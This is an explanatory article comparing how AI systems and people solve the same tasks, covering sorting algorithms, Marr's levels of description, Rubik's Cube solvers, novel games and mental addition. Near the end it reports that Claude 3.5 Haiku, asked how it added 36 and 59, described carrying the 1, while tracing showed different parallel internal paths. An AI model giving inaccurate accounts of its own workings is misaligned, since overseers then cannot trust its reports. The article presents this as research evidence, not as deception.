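# How AI systems and humans solve the same task in different ways, and why

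## What it means to solve the same task in a different way

An artificial intelligence (AI) system and a person can do equally well on a task while using different internal steps. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have compared the two on tasks ranging from adding two numbers to research mathematics. They attribute the differences mainly to hardware, which determines what a brain or a computer can compute easily, and to experience, meaning what each has learned from. The differences matter in practice because two systems that agree on ordinary cases can disagree on unusual ones.

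Two simple methods of sorting the list 4, 2, 3, 1 into ascending order show the same thing on a small scale. Bubble sort passes along the list, comparing neighbours and swapping any pair that is out of order. The first pass gives 2, 3, 1, 4, the second 2, 1, 3, 4 and the third 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts them into 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. It reaches the same result through 2, 4, 1, 3, an arrangement that never occurs when bubble sort sorts this list. Bubble sort makes nine comparisons and merge sort five. The gap is much larger on long lists. Ackley (2013), in *Beyond efficiency*, put bubble sorting a billion items at a billion billion comparisons and years of work, while quick sort, another efficient method, did the job on a laptop in under ten minutes.

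The methods also fail differently. Suppose the first comparison, of 4 with 2, gives the wrong answer. Bubble sort compares 4 with 2 again on its next pass through the list and still ends with 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort never compares them again and ends with 1, 3, 4, 2. Ackley tested this on shuffled decks of 52 cards, using a comparison step that gave a random answer 10% of the time and scoring each result by how far the cards lay from their proper places. Bubble sort made the smallest errors. When the faulty step also repeated its previous answer half the time, bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90 on a scale that ends at 1,352, while quick sort's rose above 550 and merge sort's above 650. The ranking depends on the measure, however. Elmenreich (2009), in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, weighed accuracy against the number of comparisons, and by that measure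 merge sort beats some of its rivals outright.

The two programs differ in strategy, the sequence of internal steps by which a system gets from the input to the answer. Hardware is the brain or chips that do the computing, with their limits on speed, memory, energy and communication. Both sorting programs can run on the same laptop, so hardware doesn't explain the difference between them. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also have an architecture, which consists of the network's parts, how they connect and how many steps it runs. Experience is everything a system has learned from. For people that is a lifetime of perception and teaching, and for an AI system it is the training data, their order and the training objective. A representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or network stands for something, such as a number or an object.

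### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. Shoppers expect that the order of the goods won't change the total, that buying nothing will cost nothing, and that returning an item will cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, which is why the register adds. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the schoolroom rule of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical realisation, the wires and transistors. For an ordinary computer, Love (2015) describes the three levels as the program's specification, the program and the hardware, but warns that the brain is not a computer in any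 simple sense.

The levels are only loosely tied together. A child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, Marr pointed out, on entirely different hardware. The sorting programs are the reverse case, with one problem, one machine and two algorithms. But the choice at one level does make some choices at the next easier. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary; the first notation makes it easy to spot a power of ten, the second a power of two. Hardware matters in a similar way. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas the computers of Marr's day had roughly as many connections as switching elements, which favoured doing things one after another. (The chips that run today's neural networks do thousands of multiplications at once, so this particular contrast has weakened.)

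Philosophers had already made a related point, called multiple realisability, that one mental function can exist in many kinds of physical stuff. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain although their brains differ, so pain is unlikely to be identical to one kind of brain state. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

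One good reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces to David Lewis, is that identities can hold within a domain. For example, temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid, and physicists still regard it as explained. Another is that the examples may not involve different mechanisms. Surgeons redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could apparently see with it. But Polger recounts that they saw poorly and that the rewired tissue had grown some of the anatomy of normal visual cortex, so it is doubtful that a different mechanism was doing the same job. Some AI researchers go further and argue that different systems tend to converge on the same solutions. The philosophy establishes that equal performance does not guarantee the same mechanism, but only experiments can settle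 whether the mechanisms differ in a given case.

How people and AI systems solve a task is a question about Marr's middle level, but the explanations for why their methods differ come from elsewhere. Hardware is his bottom level. Experience has no level of its own because the scheme describes a finished device, not how it came about. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) brings experience in at the top level by treating the training objective as the problem that the system solves. Architecture is also hard to place. The number of layers in a network is part of the software, yet it limits the available steps much as a slow machine would. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" for this sort of reason, since where to draw the line between levels is a choice that needs an argument.

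### How a neural network computes and learns

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) describes their scheme as in effect the first artificial neural network. Modern networks also connect many simple units, but these units can take graded values. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule. A common rule leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 1 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −1, the sum is 1.5, so the unit outputs 1.5. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. One run of an input through this fixed series of layers is called a forward pass.

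A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The program turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers transform these lists and mix in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and makes another forward pass, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes. Each pass has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, so a model can get more steps in sequence only by writing more. This is one reason many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer.

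Nobody writes the strategy into the weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The program shows the network a stretch of real text and looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is *L* = −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Calculus then gives, for every weight *w*, the rate ∂*L*/∂*w* at which the error would rise if that weight rose, and the program moves the weight a small step η in the opposite direction:

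*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

After a vast number of such steps, the network predicts text well. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and with rewards for answers that people prefer or that pass an automated check. Training produces a set of weights, billions of them in a large model, but no description of the method they carry out, so researchers have to investigate a network's strategy much as psychologists investigate a person's.

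### Brains and computers in figures

Estimates of the brain's power use run from about 15 watts, the figure in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* for some 80 billion nerve cells, to the commonly quoted 20. That is modest compared with a computer, but high for the brain's size. *The restless brain* reports that the brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and that changes in brain activity often add less than 5% to the resting level. Little of this power goes to computing in the narrow sense. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, calculated that long-distance communication in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, uses more than twenty times as much energy as computation. The gap is even larger in chips. By the figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding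 two numbers may take 20 femtojoules, and fetching them from memory about 64,000 times as much.

Signals in computer wiring travel millions of times faster than nerve signals. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) measured nerve signals in 74 epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain, by stimulating one spot and timing the response at another. Long-range connections carried signals at roughly 3 to 6 metres per second in adults and at half that speed in children. The shortest typical delay between distant regions was about 25 milliseconds, so at most forty such crossings can happen one after another in a second.

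People can also hold very little in mind at once. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives George Miller's classic estimate of seven items, plus or minus two, and Nelson Cowan's later revision to four, plus or minus one. It reports that items last 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. The items are "chunks", groups that a person treats as a unit, so with practice a person can fit more information into each. Researchers still disagree about why the limit exists. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two camps, one holding that memory has a fixed number of slots and the other that any number of items share one resource, so each is remembered less precisely as more are added. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths has argued that limits like these account for much of what is distinctive about human intelligence.

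Companies often keep the corresponding figures for language models secret, but Meta published them for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model released in 2024. It has 126 layers, so it processes each token in 126 rounds. Its context, the text it can draw on at one time, holds 128,000 tokens, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The model's training text was on the order of a hundred thousand times larger. This comparison leaves out what a child sees, touches and does, which no one has a good way of counting in tokens.

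### Four ways to find a strategy

Errors and timing require the least access to a system, since an experimenter only has to observe its behaviour. Marr wrote that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways", and he applied this test to his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio had devised an algorithm that recovered depth by matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain used a different method. The results favoured their second algorithm, which solved the same problem.

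The method also works on language models. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The gap is probably due to 30 appearing more often in written text. A model that counted one letter at a time would do about equally well on both, so the result rules out plain counting. It doesn't identify the procedure GPT-4 used instead, because several procedures could favour common numbers. Timing is less useful here than with people, because the network's forward pass has the same layers for every input. The nearest substitute is the number of tokens the model writes before answering.

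A more direct approach is to compare representations. Researchers ask people to rate how similar pairs of colours are, then compute a map that places similar colours close together, which produces the familiar colour wheel. Musical notes give a spiral, on which notes an octave apart lie near each other. Ku and colleagues describe language models whose answers to the same kind of question produced both shapes, although the models were trained largely on text. Very different experience can therefore lead to similar representations, so a similar representation is only weak evidence of a similar history. It also doesn't show how the system uses what it represents. The same limit applies to recordings from the brain and to features in a network, meaning directions or units in its activity that respond to an identifiable property of the input. A feature may track that property accurately but have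 no effect on the answer.

Interventions deal with that gap by changing the internal activity and watching the output. Neuroscientists can use light to switch chosen cells in an animal's brain on or off. In a network, researchers can run two inputs, copy the activity at one point in the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts. Such work identified "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it a more likely output. Researchers can repeat the procedure thousands of times, at any point in a network. In people such opportunities are rare and mostly come with surgery, so the evidence about humans in a comparison is usually weaker than the evidence about machines. Even a clean intervention does not explain why the system came to work that way.

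The best tool for finding out how experience shapes a strategy is the controlled training experiment, in which researchers train otherwise identical networks on different data. For instance, image classifiers that had relied on an object's texture came to rely on its shape after training on pictures in which texture did not predict the category. The architecture allowed either strategy, and the training pictures determined which one the classifiers used. Researchers cannot raise children on controlled sets of images, and what caused a strategy in a network may not have caused it in a child. Claims about how experience shaped people's strategies therefore remain inferences, though sometimes strong ones.

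### Performance and competence

All four methods can mislead if the test treats AI systems and humans differently. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they know something about gravity and drop toys because their hands are clumsy. The distinction can also confirm a difference in competence. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, but he never mastered its grammar.

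To compare people and machines fairly, Firestone proposes giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or fitting the task to each. For example, some patterns look like meaningless noise to people, but image classifiers confidently label them as, say, a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "noise". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Other differences remain even when the comparison is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. All nine stayed at or near chance, though they easily learned whether one shape enclosed another. Neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain the failure. The finding covers one family of networks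 from the late 2010s and is weak evidence about later systems.

Language models are especially sensitive to the form of a test. In experiments that Ku and colleagues review, models choosing between gambles picked the one with the highest expected value almost every time when they wrote out a chain of thought first. Without it, their choices were erratic and sometimes didn't depend on the probabilities.

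A high score can also mislead if it rests on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the usual examples but is not the rule the test was meant to measure. Melanie Mitchell, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by the presence of a ruler, which was less common in pictures of harmless growths. The human side of the comparison needs checking too. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that critics often measure machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A critic could easily make this mistake with logic. Language models are more inclined to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, which can look like a failure to reason, but psychologists had documented the same bias in people by 1983.

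## Planning under limited computation: Rubik's Cube and a reward game

A Rubik's Cube has about 43 billion billion possible positions, yet 20 moves are enough to solve any of them. People usually need many more. Griffiths (2020) notes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that the fastest human solvers use around 50. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of moves, each with a known effect on the cube, and work towards subgoals such as finishing one side. This method fits in a short booklet, but the shortest solutions have too little structure in common to be summarised that briefly.

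CFOP, a popular method among speed solvers, has four stages: solving a cross on one side, completing the first two layers, orienting the last layer's pieces and positioning them. According to *CubeTR* (2021), a program that followed CFOP mechanically needed 107 moves on average, and one that followed a beginner's method needed 186. Fast human solvers need far fewer moves than either program, probably because they notice favourable positions and merge steps, so the written method describes only part of their skill.

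### A solver trained without human examples

In 2019 researchers at the University of California, Irvine, presented DeepCubeA, which combines a neural network with a search program and learned to solve the cube without seeing any human solutions. Random turns almost never solve a scrambled cube, so a network that learned by plain trial and error would hardly ever succeed and would have nothing to learn from. Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, got round this by starting from the end. Their program took a finished cube, scrambled it with between 1 and 30 random turns, and trained the network to estimate how many turns it would take to get back. The training target for the estimate *J* of a position *s* came from the network's own estimates for the neighbouring positions:

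*J*(*s*) ← min over *a* of [1 + *J*(*s* after turn *a*)]

A finished cube has *J* = 0. If a position is one quarter turn from finished, one of its twelve possible turns finishes it, so its estimate becomes 1 + 0 = 1. Positions one turn further out then get 2, and accurate estimates gradually spread to harder positions. Training took 36 hours and used 10 billion examples.

The network gives only an estimate, so the program also has to search for a solution. For each position it reaches, the program computes *f* = 0.6*g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves made so far and *h* is the network's estimate of the number left. It takes the 10,000 positions with the lowest *f*, tries all twelve turns from each, scores the results and repeats until it reaches the finished cube. An average solve generated 6.6 million positions and took 24 seconds. People can hold about four items in mind, so they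 cannot search this way.

DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes, in 21.5 moves on average. It found a shortest solution 60.3% of the time, and most of its other solutions were two moves longer than necessary. These figures count a half turn as two moves, so the hardest positions need 26 moves rather than the 20 they need when a half turn counts as one. Speed solvers normally count a half turn as one move, so the gap between their 50 moves and DeepCubeA's 21.5 is wider than it looks.

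### Where the solver resembles people

In Lab Manager's *Researchers' Deep Learning Algorithm Solves Rubik's Cube Faster Than Any Human* (2019), the project's senior author, Pierre Baldi, gave his best guess, based on the difference in move counts, that the AI's reasoning is "completely different" from a human's. His own group had already published some evidence against this. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018) examined 640 solutions from DeepCube, DeepCubeA's predecessor. About halfway through a solution, DeepCube had often completed a 2×2×2 block in one corner. It then paired edge and corner pieces before putting them in place, much as advanced speed solvers do.

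DeepCube also often used three-move sequences in which the third move undoes the first, such as turning the front face, then the right face, then the front face back again. Such sequences move particular pieces while leaving others in place. DeepCube's 14 most common three-move sequences all had this form. The pattern made up 13.1% of three-move sequences in DeepCubeA's solutions, compared with 9.2% in the solutions of a program that always finds the shortest path. Solving the cube in few moves therefore does not fully explain how often the network uses the pattern.

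The corner block is weaker evidence. Any solution has to put some group of pieces together before the end, and McAleer and colleagues inferred the strategy from the finished solutions without intervening in the network's activity. The network could have built the block without representing it as a goal. Baldi's "completely different" is still an overstatement. The move counts show that people and the program take different paths, but not how much the two have in common while solving the cube.

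### Griffiths's three limits

Griffiths argues that people learn quickly, break problems into subgoals and teach one another because they have limited time to learn, limited computation and limited means of communicating what they know. Machines can often escape these limits, and when they do, they don't need the same traits.

People have limited time to learn. To survive, they must learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from only a few examples. Because lifespan is limited, they should also explore more when they are young and have more chances left to use what they learn. A human life lasts less than a million hours, far less time than it would take to read a large language model's training text aloud.

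A learner with so little data needs a strong inductive bias, meaning anything other than the data that influences what it concludes. A gazelle can run soon after birth because evolution has given it most of what it needs to run. AI developers can usually collect more data instead, and this has often worked better than trying to design a good bias. They can also imitate evolution through meta-learning, in which an outer round of training on many tasks adjusts a network's starting weights so that it can learn each new task from a few examples.

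For the cube, the most important limit is the one on computation. Each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and subgoals reduce the work it has to do. With twelve possible turns at each step, there are 12²⁰, or nearly 4 billion trillion, sequences of 20 moves. If a solver could split the task into four stages of five moves and plan each separately, there would be only 4 × 12⁵ sequences to consider, about a million. The solution is usually longer, because the shortest path may not pass through the chosen subgoals. Memorised sequences reduce the work further, since the solver doesn't have to plan them.

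A table of the shortest solution for every position would be impractically large, so Griffiths's description of the solutions as stored in a gigantic lookup table isn't quite right. The program behind the 20-move result uses 182 gigabytes of tables, compared with about 0.06 gigabytes for DeepCubeA's network. Each table covers only some of the pieces, so the program still has to search. Engineers, too, split the problem up when memory runs short, which fits Griffiths's view that decomposition is a response to limits.

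Limited communication means people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Instead, they rely on language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals, which allow knowledge to outlast a single life. Engineers can copy a trained network's weights exactly, or train one system on experience that many machines gathered in parallel. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be a bad outcome for a system that could pass its data to another copy. The limits make each other worse, because a short life leaves less time for a slow brain to work, and people cannot simply pool their brains to make up for it.

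Other animals live under the same limits, so the argument explains how people differ from machines but not how they differ from chimpanzees. It also allows for some machines to resemble people. Griffiths would expect an autonomous space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth to have human-like characteristics, because it would face much the same limits.

### Deciding how much to think

If thinking is costly, a sensible agent has to decide how much of it to do. Computer scientists call the problem of making this choice well rational meta-reasoning. In the classical theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A meta-reasoner also chooses a computation *c*, such as looking one more move ahead, so as to maximise

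max over *a* of E[*u*(*x*) | *a*, *c*] − cost(*c*)

Here *u*(*x*) is the value of outcome *x*, and the expectation uses the probabilities that the agent arrives at by carrying out *c*. Suppose a player will win 100 points for a correct move, and every second of thought costs one point. Suppose also that a machine can do the same thinking a hundred times faster. With invented probabilities, the options look like this:

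| Amount of thinking | Chance of a correct move | Person's net value | Machine's net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| What takes a person 10 seconds | 80% | 80 − 10 = 70 | 80 − 0.1 = 79.9 |
| What takes a person 60 seconds | 95% | 95 − 60 = 35 | 95 − 0.6 = 94.4 |

The person should stop after ten seconds and accept a one-in-five chance of a mistake, while the machine should complete the full computation. Both follow the same rule, and they differ only in how much time and effort computation takes.

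Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a way of studying the mind. They borrow a standard from AI research called bounded optimality, under which a program is optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Applied to people, this standard implies that some apparent irrationality is the best use of a limited brain. But a theorist who is free to assume how much effort thinking takes can make almost any mistake look rational, on the grounds that avoiding it would have taken too much. Assumptions about effort therefore need to be based on evidence other than the behaviour they are meant to explain.

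Griffiths's paper contains no experiment, but his argument has testable consequences. Machines should rely less on human-like simplifications as they get more computation, and people should plan further ahead when thinking takes less effort or the stakes rise. His argument would be weaker if a solver with ample computation depended on subgoals that nobody had given it, or if people kept making the same mistakes after plenty of time and practice. It also doesn't explain differences that disappear when researchers change only the content of a network's training data, as with the image classifiers that learned to rely on shape, because his limits concern how much experience a learner gets, not what that experience contains.

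In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many random turns had scrambled a cube, then varied how many positions the program's search kept at each step. The program found a shortest solution for 75% of the DeepCubeA test cubes when it kept about 260,000 positions, and for 97% when it kept about 17 million. Beyond a certain point, more training data made little difference. Extra computation during the search brought solutions closer to the ideal, as Griffiths would expect, but the experiment didn't examine whether subgoals disappeared as computation increased.

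Experience can also replace much of the computation needed to solve a task. Because of its training, DeepCube expanded only 1,136 positions per solve on average, whereas a classical search that guarantees the shortest solution expands 122 billion. DeepCube's solutions were longer, with a median of 30 moves.

### How people judge unfamiliar games

If people use little computation when they think, this should be visible when they meet a problem for the first time. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, tested this with more than 1,000 people and 121 variations on noughts and crosses, with boards of different sizes and altered rules. In some games, a player who completed a line lost. Before anyone had made a move, one group of 238 people judged how each game would probably end, and a second group of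 246 judged how much fun it would be. Another 302 people played some of the games once each, and 314 watched recordings and predicted the next move.

The researchers compared these judgements with a computer model called the Intuitive Gamer. The model looks one move ahead and scores each option by how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. To judge a whole game, it simulates about six matches against itself and uses the results. These matches often run to the end, but the model still chooses each move by looking only one move ahead.

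The Intuitive Gamer model accounted for 81% of the variation between games in people's predictions of the outcome. This was close to the 82% obtained by using half of the participants' answers to predict the other half's. A model that searched about five moves ahead reached 65%, and one that moved at random reached 47%. The five-move model needed about 500 times as many board evaluations as the Intuitive Gamer. When people actually played, the Intuitive Gamer fitted their play best of the three models in 37 of 41 games. It did worse on ordinary noughts and crosses, which people already know, and on some games in which completing a line loses. Late in a match, when fewer moves remain, models that looked further ahead fitted about as well.

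Some players also had to decide whether continuing was worth the effort. Opponents accepted 83 of 142 draw offers. Their choices tracked the expected value of playing on and the effort it would likely take, and they were willing to continue from a somewhat worse position if the game was fun. This is close to meta-reasoning in the formal sense, though the analysis was exploratory.

The study is good evidence that shallow simulation describes how novices behave, but it doesn't show that a limit of the brain causes the shallowness. The researchers didn't vary the participants' mental capacity, and a different process could produce similar judgements. People also plan more deeply in games of this type after practice, so inexperience must be part of the explanation. The games were all similar to one that most people learned as children, so the study doesn't show what people do with a game unlike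 any they know.

### The reward game

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a player makes ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by 30 links, each worth between −50 and 400 points. Planning ahead is difficult because only the links leaving the starting point are visible at first, and others appear as the player reaches new points. The obvious strategy of taking the largest visible reward at each move yields at most 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200, because the 400-point links can be reached only after three losses. A player who accepts three losses of 50 and then makes seven gains of 400 ends with 2,650.

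The experiment involved 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them and tried the same network themselves. Then they solved new networks, and the next generation could learn from their recorded moves. Participants knew that some of the players they could choose might be machines, but not which ones.

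None of the 195 people in the first generation discovered the better strategy alone. In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered it at any stage, and four others then learned it from that person. Small neural networks trained by trial and error discovered it in under five minutes.

The machines found the better strategy through practice, not by planning further ahead during the game. Like the human players, they could see only the links leading out of their current position, and Brinkmann and colleagues gave them no planning procedure. But they had practised 20,000 times on 1,000 networks, while a person in the first generation practised on six. Early in training, the machines too settled on the obvious strategy, and they moved to the better one later. The difference therefore fits Griffiths's limit on time more closely than his limit on how much a person can compute during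 a move, although the machines needed fast hardware to practise that much in five minutes.

Lack of practice is probably only part of the reason people missed the strategy. Their odds of trying a path with three losses were about 70% lower than those of a comparable player moving at random, so they avoided the experience that would have taught them better. First-generation players who had more chances to learn showed no clear reduction in this tendency. That counts against practice time as the only explanation, but six practice networks are still very few. The experiment gave people far less practice than the machines had, so the reason they missed the strategy remains partly an inference.

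The researchers did directly test whether people pass the strategy on, by randomly assigning them to populations with or without machines. In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, the better strategy survived in every later generation, long after the machines were gone. In the other 6, players used it for a while before it died out. Most participants (87%) chose to learn from the highest scorer available, and by the last generation every player in the mixed populations had a line of teachers going back to a machine.

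They had learned a strategy and not just a sequence of moves, since each network was new to the player and copying old moves would have failed. Between 30% and 50% of people in the later generations of the mixed populations also explained in writing that they accepted losses on purpose. But people did not pass on the strategy as reliably as machines would by copying weights. The mixed populations' advantage fell from about 405 points in the first generation that learned from the machines to about 229 three generations later.

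Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the game to get this result. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help, and they could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers also excluded the roughly 9% of networks in which taking the largest immediate reward beat seeking losses. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can find a strategy that people overlook but can learn from one another, though it does not show how many real problems have such strategies.

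## Adding two numbers

Most adults can add 36 and 59 in their heads in a few seconds, and a language model can give the answer without writing out any steps. Psychologists have long asked people how they do such sums, and researchers have recently traced how neural networks do them, so addition allows an unusually close comparison of strategies.

### Mental arithmetic

Schools teach people to add from right to left. To add 36 and 59, a person adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down 5 and carries 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. Someone adding in their head may prefer to round 59 up to 60, add 36 to get 96, and take away the extra 1. They could also add the tens first, 30 + 50 = 80, and then add the 15 from the units.

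These methods all use small sums that adults know by heart, such as 6 + 9 = 15. Children take years to reach that point. To add 4 and 3, a beginner counts to four, then counts to three, then counts the total from one to seven. Later, according to *Materials count*, a study of children's addition, they start at 4 and count on to 5, 6, 7. Eventually they mostly recall the answer or break the problem up, so that 4 + 7 becomes 4 + 6 = 10 and then 10 + 1 = 11. People still frequently split an addition that crosses a ten into two parts, according to *Decade effects in mental addition*, as when 36 + 9 becomes 36 + 4 = 40 and then 40 + 5 = 45.

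In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018) had 48 students add pairs of two-digit numbers in their heads and explain their method after each one. About half the students were anxious about mathematics. When the units came to less than ten, both groups added the units and then the tens on 74% of problems. When the units produced a carry, this figure fell to 50% for the less anxious students and 27% for the more anxious ones. Students rounded one number up and then corrected the result on about a fifth of the carry problems, compared with about 2% of the others. The more anxious students often pictured the sum written out vertically. Almost nobody recalled a complete two-digit sum from memory.

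Carrying added an average of 1.8 seconds to the response times of less anxious students and 3.9 seconds to those of more anxious students. Students who did better on a planning puzzle also made fewer mistakes, especially on carry problems. Both results fit the idea that carrying uses limited working memory, but they are correlations, because the experiment didn't change how much anyone had to remember. The problems were also harder than 36 + 59, since every total was above 100. The students reported their own strategies, and people can be wrong about how they reached an answer.

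### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers can check the strategy a language model reports against its internal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers did this for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal activity, then used it to trace which features contributed to the answer.

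Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 using separate paths that work in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another path computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. This feature then activates one for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. In the last layers, the signals from these paths combine to favour 95.

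The estimate can be rough. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out the right one. For example, 95 is the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. No step in this account carries a 1, because the estimate already includes the carry when it puts the sum of 36 and 59 near ninety rather than eighty.

The researchers tested the account by reversing the activity of chosen features. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. That answer has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is incomplete. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number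 weakened the estimate without affecting the last-digit path.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model was filling in the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses a general table of last digits rather than just memorised answers to particular questions. But Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

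When asked how it had got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced how it had produced that answer and found the same parallel paths as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. If so, it would give the textbook explanation whatever its internal steps were. A model's own account is therefore weak evidence about its strategy, though the error doesn't imply an attempt to deceive.

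### Addition as rotation

Claude's last-digit path does a kind of modular addition, in which only the remainder after division by some number matters. Clocks are the familiar case: five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Some networks represent numbers in much the same way, as positions on circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* sits at an angle of 360° × *a*/*T*, so counting up by *T* leads back to the same place. To add two numbers, the network rotates from the first by the angle of the second. For 36 + 59, four circles give the following:

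| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle after rotation | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The other circles are useful because neighbouring numbers on the last one are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise in the network's activity could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbours are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the one with period 2. Together, the circles give a rough size and an exact last digit, as Claude's paths do.

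A network stores a point on a circle by its coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. If θ and φ are the angles of the two numbers, the standard formulas for the coordinates of their sum are

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ · cos φ − sin θ · sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ · cos φ + cos θ · sin φ

On the circle with period 10, 36 is at about (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at about (0.81, −0.59). The first formula gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1 and the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The point (−1, 0) lies at 180°, the position of 5. The formulas work even when the angles add up to more than a full turn, so no separate step is needed to subtract ten.

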